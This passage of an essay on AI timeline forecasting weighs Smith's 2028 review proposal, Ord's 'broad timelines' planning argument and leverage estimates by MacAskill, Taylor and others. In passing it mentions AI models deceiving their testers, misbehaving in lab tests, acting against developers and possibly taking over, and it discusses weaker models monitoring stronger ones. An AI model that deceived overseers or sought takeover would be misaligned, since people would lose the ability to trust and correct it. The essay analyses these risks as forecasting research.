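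One reader thought 2032 or 2034 would be a more reasonable review date, expecting growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030, but doubted that a common date was worth much. Another expected signs of a slowdown as early as 2027 or 2028 if companies were unwilling to build the next generation of giant training systems. The commenter Random Developer, who tests language models professionally, thought that one missing insight might close half the remaining distance to AGI. Random Developer therefore considered 2028 a terrible year for changing one's mind, because "AI Doom" and "AI fizzle" would look much the same until then.

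The most cautious suggestion was to wait to reconsider until the community was 99% sure that disaster should already have happened. The forecaster in the opening example gives a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive after 2055, so by her forecast the review would come well into the second half of the century. Most people now working in the field would have retired by then. To be useful, the review has to come early enough to change what they do, which means accepting some risk of relaxing too soon.

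### How far a quiet 2028 should move a forecast

Suppose two people each see a 25% chance that fear has badly distorted the community's forecasts, and both assume that transformative AI could not arrive before 2028 if the forecasts are distorted in this way. One gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by the start of 2028, and the other gives it 60%. If it has not arrived by then, the first person's estimate of the chance of distortion rises from 25% to about 31% (0.25 ÷ 0.80), and the second person's rises to about 63% (0.25 ÷ 0.40).

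| Chance of arrival by the start of 2028 | Chance of no arrival | Chance of distorted forecasts, before | Chance of distorted forecasts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 25% | 31% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% | 63% |

The first person has learned very little, as Habryka said. The second should now think something was probably wrong with the forecasts, and has good reason to hold the review Smith wants.

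The first person can learn more by looking for warning signs, such as AI that does a large share of AI research. Suppose she sees a 30% chance of no such signs by 2028 if the forecasts are sound, and a 90% chance if fear has distorted them. If none appear, her probability that fear has distorted the forecasts rises from 25% to 50%. One reader reasoned similarly that if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, their probability that current methods will scale to superintelligence would fall from about 80% to about 70%.

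If transformative AI has not arrived by the start of 2028, expected dates would also move back. The forecaster in the opening example gives a 10% chance of arrival in 2027. If 2027 passes without it, her median moves from the end of 2030 to about the end of 2032, but her probability for 2028 rises from 18% to 20%. She would then have more reason than she has now to expect transformative AI within twelve months, so it would be a bad time to relax.

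The essay *My AI Opinions* (2026) contains a forecast with a longer tail. It defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the chance by 2034 falls to 33% and the chance by 2045 to 67%. The median moves from 2034 to around 2040, assuming the probability is spread evenly between 2034 and 2045. That shift is enough to justify starting some slower projects, but a one-in-three chance of AGI within seven years is still reason to worry.

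These updates are mainly about when AI will arrive. As one commenter argued, a delay is weak evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be. The commenter would become more optimistic if progress needed even more computing power than current trends imply, or if algorithms improved slowly despite widespread use of capable coding software. In reply to similar points, Smith said he was asking instead what people should expect to see if distress was driving their focus on doom. He accepted that watching forecasts slip was a slow and noisy way to find out.

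### Easing off now and sprinting later

One commenter thought Smith had the order backwards, and argued that people should relax more now and sprint harder as the end approaches. Some would keep sprinting as a hedge, but a smaller fraction than now. The commenter said anyone who really believed the end was less than two years away should disregard this advice. They also said they did their best work in short, intense bursts followed by rest, and that burnout was a big reason for deciding to take things more easily. Smith agreed, and said he hadn't thought relaxing immediately was a real option.

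The order makes sense if people can sprint only for a limited time, because they should save the effort for when it matters most. But they have to recognise the final stretch when it starts. Suppose transformative AI arrives after five years. A steady worker produces 1 unit of work a year. Someone saving effort for a final sprint produces 0.9 a year for four years, then 1.3 in the fifth if she recognises in time that it is the last, and 0.9 if she doesn't.

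| Worth of a unit of work in the last year | Steady worker's total | Late sprinter, if she recognises it | Late sprinter, if she misses it | Chance of recognising it that she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Twice as much | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 75% |
| Four times as much | 8.0 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 50% |

Someone heading for burnout at her present pace may lose nothing by easing off, so the plan suits her better than these figures suggest. For everyone else, a 75% chance of recognising the last year in time seems optimistic. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* points out that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model is highly sensitive to how quickly growth in the length of tasks AI can handle will accelerate, which is hard to estimate from the little data available. Changing this one number can move the predicted arrival of AI that automates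 coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

A company might also keep the decisive evidence to itself. Random Developer thought that somebody might already have found the missing insight and be training on it. Habryka expected pressure to increase gradually, without a sharp signal. Someone waiting for a clear start to the final sprint could therefore miss it or wear herself out on false alarms. A researcher also cannot sprint through four years of experiments in one year if they must be done in sequence.

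The hedge reduces the damage if everyone else misses the signs. But no individual can sprint indefinitely, so someone would have to organise people to take turns. The commenter did not say who should sprint or for how long.

Another reader was planning a post urging people to act for about a year as if timelines were short and then re-evaluate. They preferred to work hard early, reasoning that the world was just waking up to AI and that powerful interests would be harder to dislodge later. But they had tried working harder and "immediately burned out more than seemed useful", even as a short-term trade.

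A commenter named Ben said he had worked about as hard as he knew how since around 2015, and thought he would work similarly hard if his timelines shortened by five years or lengthened by fifteen. He worked 50 hours in some weeks and 70 hours in others, depending on his projects, and took two to four weeks of holiday a year. He said he could not simply decide to work harder. When he had been burned out, the cause was usually his working environment or his own psychological mistakes.

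Someone who had burned out warned Ben that he sounded just as they had before it happened, and argued that anyone working 70 hours a week needs at least four weeks off a year. Taking four weeks off instead of two wouldn't reduce total output if it made the remaining weeks just over 4% more productive, which is a modest requirement. The same person also claimed that people become less effective very quickly after 40 hours a week and soon do more harm than good. Another reader, who worked about 60 hours a week, asked for evidence and said this contradicted their experience. The munitions records also don't support a limit that low, at least for physical work.

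Ben's approach avoids having to guess when the end will come. It works for people who already have a pace they can keep up and projects worth doing on either timeline, but it does not help someone choose between a six-month project and a five-year one.

### Whether January 2028 will feel like mid-2025

Smith never specified what "basically like it does today" would mean. In *AI #123*, published soon after the post, Zvi strongly opposed relaxing at the start of 2028 merely because AGI had not arrived, but he found it highly reasonable to relax about timelines if little had changed since 2025. He would count it as very strong evidence if the leading models 30 months later did not seem substantially stronger than OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, even if many more people were using AI.

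People can check this version against estimates of what models can do. METR had just estimated that three leading models could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 65 to 90 minutes. Similar estimates in January 2028 would meet Zvi's condition.

As of December 2026 that looks very unlikely, given the acceleration that METR's investigators found at Anthropic. Even if progress stopped tomorrow, developers would have models substantially stronger than those of mid-2025. The change may be less obvious to people who don't work on AI. In June 2026 *My AI Opinions* still described AI as confused, poor at acting independently and prone to making things up, all complaints that Smith's readers would have recognised.

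Companies and governments have changed their positions too. In the summer of 2025, the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and Jack Clark of Anthropic was urging Congress to pass sensible federal rules before an accident led to bad ones. By June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. President Trump had also signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations of the most advanced models. A company's request for the option to pause would have been unusual in mid-2025, though it does not prove that AI is dangerous.

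Incidents are harder to use as a test. Readers of *Consider chilling out in 2028* could already point to concrete cases of AI models misbehaving, and one reader thought these made Smith's theory much less plausible. Smith replied that good evidence of danger does not show how much people are exaggerating it out of fear. If a system acted against its developer's wishes and caused harm that outsiders could verify, that would be a much clearer break with 2025 than more misbehaviour in laboratory tests.

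Smith later explained that he had expected things to look ever more dire by 2028 and wanted to know whether the cause would be real events or a Shepard tone. Alarm has grown since then. If fear were simply making people predict disaster too early, their forecast dates should keep moving later, as Kokotajlo's had in the year before Smith wrote. But in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding earlier, and several colleagues moved their own forecasts earlier too.

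Fear might also lead people to move their predicted dates earlier, so predictions that can already be checked are better evidence. *AI #123* cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which the median biosecurity expert expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2034. AI models had done it by April 2025. Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress provides similar evidence. These results count against the idea that people generally exaggerate how fast AI is improving, but not against the idea that they exaggerate the danger.

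Habryka's objection to the date was sound in 2025 but has become weaker for some forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, resembles the person in the calculation who gave 60%, although its milestone comes before transformative AI. If that milestone has not arrived by January 2028, the project should seriously reconsider how it makes forecasts. People who expect AI in the late 2030s will still have learned little by then.

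Smith also foresaw that people might credit the warnings if *AI 2027* failed to come true. If governments or companies do slow AI down in 2027, forecasters will learn almost nothing from a quiet January 2028 about whether their dates were too early.

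## Toby Ord's case for planning across a wide range of dates

People who expect AI in the late 2030s would learn little from a quiet January 2028, and they have to decide what to work on before then. Toby Ord advises planning for the whole range of dates that informed people find credible. He posted Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2026, after giving a version of it as a conference talk in San Francisco. He argues that most people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, and should choose their projects accordingly.

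### Two reasons for a wide spread

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years would have to think it very unlikely that equally capable people see the matter more clearly, but Ord reckons that they do half the time. Those people also come from many fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

Some of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different things, which is no reason to be less sure of any one forecast. Ord's best example avoids this problem. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra all estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his estimate later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord thinks a simple mixture of the three distributions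 would make a decent forecast.

A researcher should move her forecast toward other people's according to how much she trusts them. She might give transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 while her colleague gives it 10%. If she thinks they are equally likely to be right, she should move to 35%. If she thinks she is twice as likely to be right, she should move only to about 43%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay, said that deferring to other experts did not lengthen his timelines by much. He had formed his views by talking to a wide range of people, so he may have already taken their arguments into account. Ord's first reason applies more strongly to someone who has heard only one side.

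The second reason is that individual forecasters are very unsure themselves. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but even his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median is 2038, and his interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. It implies a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord imagines a smart policymaker concluding that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". He admits this undersells the forecast, but he thinks it is a much better summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five years.

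The second reason is mainly a warning against treating a forecast's median as a date. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast already has broad timelines in Ord's sense, so she could accept the whole argument without changing her beliefs, though she might still have to change her plans.

### Turning uncertainty into plans

Ord expects some government ministers to hear that experts disagree and pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Other people may want to wait until the uncertainty clears up, but Ord thinks it probably won't until transformative AI arrives, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible.

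Ord extended the volcano example in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. A town that might have only a year before an eruption needs an evacuation plan, because it cannot build defences against lava that quickly. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build defences.

Ord recommends some hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI, and he thinks governments, civil society and academics do far too little of it. He thinks people who already specialise in AI risk may do too much, betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. He bases this on seeing many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is working on.

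One reader of the essay thought specialists were hedging badly against early arrival, with too many people working on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and too few trying to delay dangerous AI. The reader also thought that people researching other problems were assuming they had plenty of time, and had seen almost no reports on those problems that asked how anyone would solve them if timelines were short. This criticism could be right even if the field talks constantly about 2028, because its researchers could still be doing work that won't be ready by then. A funder could check by sorting its grants by the year in which it expects results.

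### What might be different in 2035

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the world to look broadly as it does now, probably with the same American president and the same leading companies. If it arrives in 2035, Forethought's essay suggests that much could have changed:

- The United States will be in the presidential term after next, with unknown people in charge.
- AI may rest on different core technology, since nine years before the essay there were no large language models.
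- Other companies may lead, perhaps because a financial bubble burst and took out the early leaders.
- China may be ahead on chips, because American export controls will have given it 13 years in which to build its own industry.
- China may also have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips.
- Unemployment may have passed 10%, and the public may have strong feelings about AI.
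- People who warned about AI may have lost their influence because so many years went by without a catastrophe.

Ord doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are, but together they make a fair case against plans that depend on the details of the present. He concludes that people should be more open to approaches that could not work today, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments. For example, he said in the interview that starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless with two years left, but could be the most important project of all with ten.

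He also wants people to avoid statements that will make them look discredited if AI comes late. This is in tension with his wish for governments to hedge more, because a vivid early date is one way to get their attention. Readers argued about whether *AI 2027* should have used a later year to avoid being discredited. One of its co-authors said that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. Ord suggested telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That is harder to turn into a headline, but it would still be credible if AI didn't arrive in 2027.

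### Slow projects and the five-year book

Ord argues for projects that many people with short timelines have stopped considering. These include doing a doctorate, writing a book, doing foundational research, starting new fields, organisations and movements, making a major career change, training students, and working up through a government or a large organisation. He says most of these would be worse than quicker options if only the next three years counted.

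Ord's main example is writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait another year or more for it to influence anyone. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. If the book is worthless if AI arrives that soon and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be if AI were certain to come later.

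The same calculation works for shorter forecasts. The alternative in the table is a quick project with immediate results. The last column assumes work done now is worth twice as much as work that produces results later, because so few people are doing it yet.

| Chance of AI within five years | Who might hold this view | Value the book keeps | How much better than the quick project it must be | If work now counts double |
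|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ord | 80% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | Greenblatt, for full automation of AI research | 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | Someone almost sure of early arrival | 10% | 10 times | 20 times |

The forecaster in the opening example is close to the second row, with about a 53% chance by the end of 2031. Greenblatt's milestone would probably come before transformative AI, so he might think a book keeps more than half its value.

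Ord himself mentions the adjustment in the last column and says it sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. The title of Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the size of this adjustment is disputed. Ord guesses that, even after such adjustments, a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

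The calculation assumes that the book has either its full effect or none, which is too simple. An author who has spent two years on a book about AI policy will know things that are useful in a crisis, even if the book never appears. And a book that begins to have influence six months before transformative AI arrives will achieve less than one with a decade to spread.

The loss is much greater for projects that depend on compounding. Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years later, and Ord thinks it did thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. A hypothetical movement that starts with 20 members and grows by 44% a year would have about 10,000 members after 17 years, but only about 120 after five. A similar organisation founded in 2026 would turn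 17 in 2043, five years after Ord's median date for transformative AI, so by his forecast it would probably not reach that size in time.

Ord's other examples are also successes. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close. He now meets people who work on the largest risks because they read it. These cases show that a slow project can do a great deal of good if there is time, but not how often one does, because Ord doesn't count the books nobody read or the organisations that closed after three years. The essay is therefore of little help to someone choosing a doctorate in 2026, who needs to know how good a typical one is.

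### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He thought effort would matter more if this happened early, partly because the near future is easier to plan for and partly because he considered early arrival riskier. He also expected work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI came late, while work aimed at late dates would tend to be less useful if AI came early.

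This asymmetry matters most for Ord's argument. If Greenblatt is right, preparing for 2028 also does much of the preparation for 2035. That is plausible for some work, since a good method of catching an AI that deceives its users might help for many years. It is less plausible for political work, where Ord expects new leaders and new companies by 2035. Another reader worried about harm as well as waste, saying that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building more powerful systems themselves, arguing that somebody careful should be in the lead.

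Ord's later interview amounts to a partial reply. He agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society will be least ready. But he rejected general advice to stick to projects with quick results. He said the chance that AI comes first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but a project that would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative could still be far better. The arithmetic is right, since a project ten times as good as its rival is still five times as good after a 50% loss. The disagreement is over how many people have such a project available.

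He also proposed that people specialise, so that someone is preparing for each plausible period but no individual has to prepare for all of them. People who can achieve something now should carry on, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not abandon it merely because AI might come first. This is a better reply to Greenblatt than the book calculation. Even if most of the effort should go to preparing for early arrival, the hundredth person to work on that will probably add less than the first person to prepare for 2035.

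### Which deadline counts

Ord's definition of transformative AI contains several thresholds, and readers pointed out that AI might cross them at different times. The thresholds include doubling the rate of technological progress, making half of all people permanently unemployable, and being able to take over the world if misaligned. One LessWrong reader expected the ability to take over to come years after the others. Another replied that if AI had taken so many jobs and sped up technology so much, it would also be improving itself very quickly, so the gap would be short. The first reader then said only that a long gap was plausible.

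Ord accepted that his thresholds are vague and could be reached at different times. He said he wanted to forecast the date by which people must have had their effect, and that a more precise measure would correspond less closely to that date. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs could end up depending on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans.

His answer is reasonable for alignment research, which has to succeed before AI is able to take over. Other projects have different deadlines. A plan to retrain workers has to be ready before they lose their jobs, even if AI won't be able to take over for another ten years. Authors and founders therefore need to forecast when the change that would make their own project useless will happen.

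### How the evidence of 2026 bears on the range

Within weeks of Ord's essay, the AI Futures Project moved up its forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In July, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and had just interviewed Ord, said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that his own timelines had shortened by about a year. He now found fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He quoted Paul Christiano, then working on AI governance for the US government, who had written in March that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends".

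Moving Ord's whole forecast a year earlier wouldn't weaken his argument much. The chance of transformative AI within five years would rise from 20% to about 24%, and the book would keep 76% of its value instead of 80%.

Wiblin also thought a much slower path, lasting into the mid-2030s, was still a real possibility. Nobody knows how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, or whether training on coding and mathematics makes it better at messier work. A shortage of computing power might also slow research even after AI has replaced the researchers. As an example of messy work, he described an AI system managing a café in Stockholm. It opened the café and hired two baristas, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

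Forecasts shortened further after the summer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed *AI 2027* had predicted. Its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects regulation or a pause should allow more time. In November, the project forecast a 35–65% chance of fully automated white-collar work before 2028, which weakens the case for slow projects. If that milestone would make a book useless, a 35% chance of reaching it leaves a book begun in December 2026 with at most 65% of its expected value, and a 65% chance leaves at most 35%. The book might still be worth writing, but would have to be much better than the alternatives.

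Ord's median was still 2038 when 80,000 Hours interviewed him on 2 July, though he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He gave several reasons for expecting it later, including that companies can't keep increasing computing power at the recent rate and that the biggest gains have come in subjects where a computer can check the answer. He also thought that even a superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, without the experience and relationships that senior jobs require. It might need between six months and 20 years to acquire them.

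That delay is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than the technology. It is less reassuring about safety, because a system that would be a poor chief executive of Apple might still be able to break into computers or deceive its testers, and Ord treats the ability to take over as the deadline for alignment. His interview also took place four months before the AI Futures Project's November forecast, so his unchanged median can't be treated as a response to the acceleration that METR's investigators found at Anthropic.

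The new evidence has moved many forecasts earlier, but they still cover a wide range of dates. Someone could now think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 and still see a 20% chance of it arriving after 2045. She should prepare more for early arrival than she would have in March, but the later dates are still likely enough to plan for.

### What the essay implies about pace

Ord writes that "none of this implies we can slack off". He compares the situation to a race that could be a sprint or a marathon, and says that time matters in either case. Commenting on Salamon's post, Shmi used the same comparison to argue that people must pace themselves, but Ord doesn't draw that conclusion. He doesn't discuss working hours, rest or burnout, and his only advice about daily habits is to spend less time following AI news.

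Readers liked the essay, which scored 227 on the Effective Altruism Forum. One who had heard the talk called it "annoyingly helpful", because the premise was obvious but its implications were not, and thought it might have sped up an important life decision. Someone who picks one date at least knows what to prepare for, whereas a LessWrong reader found taking the uncertainty seriously "difficult and stressful" and said that trying to do so tended to produce wishful thinking.

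Specialisation could relieve some of that stress. A researcher who is building an institution for the 2030s can leave next year's emergency to colleagues without feeling that she has neglected it. But spreading projects over many dates protects the field more than it protects each person's health. If someone sprints on a two-year project and AI arrives later than she expected, other people will have prepared for that, but she will still be burned out.

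Pace also affects whether slow projects succeed. Suppose a doctoral student works so hard that she has a 10% chance each year of burning out and quitting. Her chance of getting through a five-year doctorate without burning out is 59%. On Ord's forecast, burnout is a greater threat to her doctorate than AI, and her chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives is about 47%. A gentler pace that cut the yearly risk to 3% but stretched the doctorate to six years would raise that chance to about 63%. On the opening forecaster's shorter timeline, it would raise the chance from 28% to about 37%. For a three-month project, the same yearly risks would hardly matter, and finishing sooner could easily be worth the strain.

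## Whether effort counts for more if AI comes soon

A student who finishes her doctorate before transformative AI arrives might still have done more good with work that took less time. A year of effort may achieve more if AI comes in 2028 than if it comes in 2040. If the difference is large enough, she should work as though AI will come early even if she thinks it probably won't. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how large the difference is.

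### The case for acting on early dates

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives four reasons to favour early dates. Two are familiar from the debate over Ord's essay: fewer people will have worked on safety by then, and the near future is easier to plan for. The third is that, for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in AI arriving unusually early. The fourth is option value. Someone who prepares for 2028 can turn to later dates if AI hasn't arrived by then, but someone who prepares for 2040 has no time to change plans if AI comes in 2028.

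Lintz (2025) made the case more strongly in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, writing that there was "a good chance we're entering crunch time". He thought many AI governance strategies were obsolete because of recent events, including Donald Trump's return to office and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had matched leading American methods at far lower cost. He advised people to give much less weight to plans that needed several years, and to consider jobs inside AI companies, because he expected outsiders to lose access to the best models.

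Lintz thought that even a 30% chance of AI within four years could justify making that case a top priority. The arithmetic supports this if effort counts for enough more in the early case. If it counts three times as much, the early case has a weight of 0.9 (0.3 × 3) against 0.7 for everything later, or 56% of the total. But he did not want everyone to switch. He warned against alienating Democrats, who might be back in power before AI arrived, and thought that some people could work on longer-term plans.

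The argument from danger is less straightforward than it looks, because Delaney also gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. People who think early arrival means almost certain disaster may do more good by preparing for later dates, when they still have a chance. Both arguments fit an S-shaped curve relating effort to the chance of success, which he calls the logistic success curve. On such a curve, a little extra effort raises the chance of success, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). The effect is largest when the odds are even and very small when success or failure is almost certain. Two invented forecasters show what follows:

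| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI comes early | Chance if it comes late | Where the same effort achieves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 95% | Early, by 4.4 times |
| Pessimist | 5% | 40% | Late, by 5 times |

The optimist and the pessimist both think AI is much more dangerous if it comes soon, but only the optimist should concentrate on that case for that reason. The pessimist's answer could still change if few people are working on the problem, since one more person might move a small field further along the curve than a large one.

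Delaney finds the reasons to plan for early dates somewhat stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast. For the forecaster in the opening example, that is about the end of February 2029, compared with a median at the end of 2030. He calls this rule very simplistic. He says people at AI companies should plan for earlier dates than that and high-school students for later ones, even if they have the same forecast.

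### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

In January 2026 Forethought published a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor that disputes the usual case for focusing on scenarios where AI arrives early. They accept that these scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but object that people forget to ask how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented. Preventing one achieves less if the world then falls to a dictator than if it goes on to flourish.

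They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from lowering the chance that AI takes over, and its size depends on how good the future would otherwise be. Trajectory impact comes from making a future without takeover better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. It counts only if humanity avoids takeover, so its size depends on how likely that is. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the formula:

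Δ*EV* = (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*)

- Δ*EV* is the expected good that the work does, given a particular arrival date.
- *Pb* is the chance of avoiding AI takeover under some baseline, such as doing nothing, and *Px* is the chance if people make the best use of their resources.
- *Kb* and *Kx* are the value of a future without takeover in the same two cases. The scale runs from 0, the value of the future after a takeover, to 1, the best achievable future.

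The first part of the formula is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. Their sum, *PxKx* − *PbKb*, is the expected value with the work minus the expected value without it. MacAskill and Taylor assume for simplicity that nobody can improve a future in which AI has taken over.

Suppose one team works on alignment and only lowers the risk of AI takeover, while another works on preventing coups and only improves what happens if there is no AI takeover.

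| | AI arrives in 2027 | AI arrives in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of takeover without either team | 40% | 20% |
| Value of a future without takeover | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Alignment team lowers the risk by | 3 points | 2 points |
| Good done by the alignment team | 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0060 | 0.02 × 0.28 = 0.0056 |
| Coup-prevention team raises the value by | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Good done by the coup-prevention team | 0.60 × 0.010 = 0.0060 | 0.80 × 0.015 = 0.0120 |

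In this example, AI is twice as dangerous if it arrives in 2027 as it is if it arrives in 2035, and the alignment team can reduce the risk by 1.5 times as much. The team still does only slightly more good in 2027, because the future it saves is worth less. If it could lower the 2027 risk by only 2.5 percentage points, it would do more good in 2035. The coup-prevention team does twice as much good in 2035, so it should prepare for that date unless it thinks AI is more than twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035.

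### The estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To estimate the value of a future without takeover, they assume that nearly all of it comes from the chance of reaching a near-best future. They then multiply the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. Each estimate assumes no takeover and none of the failures listed before it.

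| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or engineered disease | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and reach good bargains with one another | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
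| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor explains how she estimated the first row of her table. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and in that case a 22% chance of a coup. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, with about a 50% chance that power then becomes extremely concentrated. The combined risk is about 24%. For 2045, the American coup risk is much lower, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50%. The total is then about 27%, close to the 25% in her table, so the risk changes little in size while its likely source shifts from the United States to China.

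By Taylor's estimates, a future without takeover is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. In the published figures, such a future is also worth more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2045, by 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. Taylor's 93% figure is too high, because her four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 instead of 0.14. Correcting this reduces it to about 75% but doesn't change the order of the dates.

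Taylor values the future after 2027 nearly five times as highly as MacAskill does, mainly because he considers the possibility that only a narrow set of values is good enough. This difference matters less than it might seem because leverage depends on how the estimates for different dates compare, not on their absolute size.

They conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early dates if they want to prevent takeover. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully without time to train people or set up organisations. Slower progress might also give funders longer to pay for AI systems to do safety research.

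For people trying to improve the future after takeover is avoided, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for AI to arrive around 2045. They expect a lower risk of takeover by then, partly because there will have been more safety research. They also expect AI to improve more slowly, making it easier for weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. But today's models learn human values from human writing and later ones might not, which could raise the risk. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether people could improve the future more in 2045. People would know more and have more money, but AI safety researchers currently have close ties to leading AI companies and would lose influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

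Greenblatt mentioned a similar argument when he told readers of Ord's *Broad Timelines* to focus on short timelines. He had most sympathy for the counterargument that much of the field's work should go towards better futures, and that such work has higher leverage if AI comes later. He doubted both claims, but was very uncertain.

MacAskill and Taylor call their note rough, say its simplifying assumptions are too strong, and describe several of their numbers as "illegible guesses". They had expected later dates to come out best and had not appreciated how much China's growing influence would affect the result. They write that 2027 could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They care more about the idea that people should count the value of the future they are saving. That idea holds even if every number is wrong, but a 29% difference between two guesses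 is not a good enough reason to choose a career.

### A master's degree before 2029

*Timelines to what?*, a post by tlevin in Multiplier, the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving, applies leverage to a career decision. Its example is someone considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree are worth 7 units and five years with it are worth 5 × 1.4 = 7.

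Tlevin thinks such calculations should look at when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since these will fall both before and after any one milestone. He takes the spread of decisions from a conversation with Greenblatt and adds his own multipliers for leverage:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
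| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

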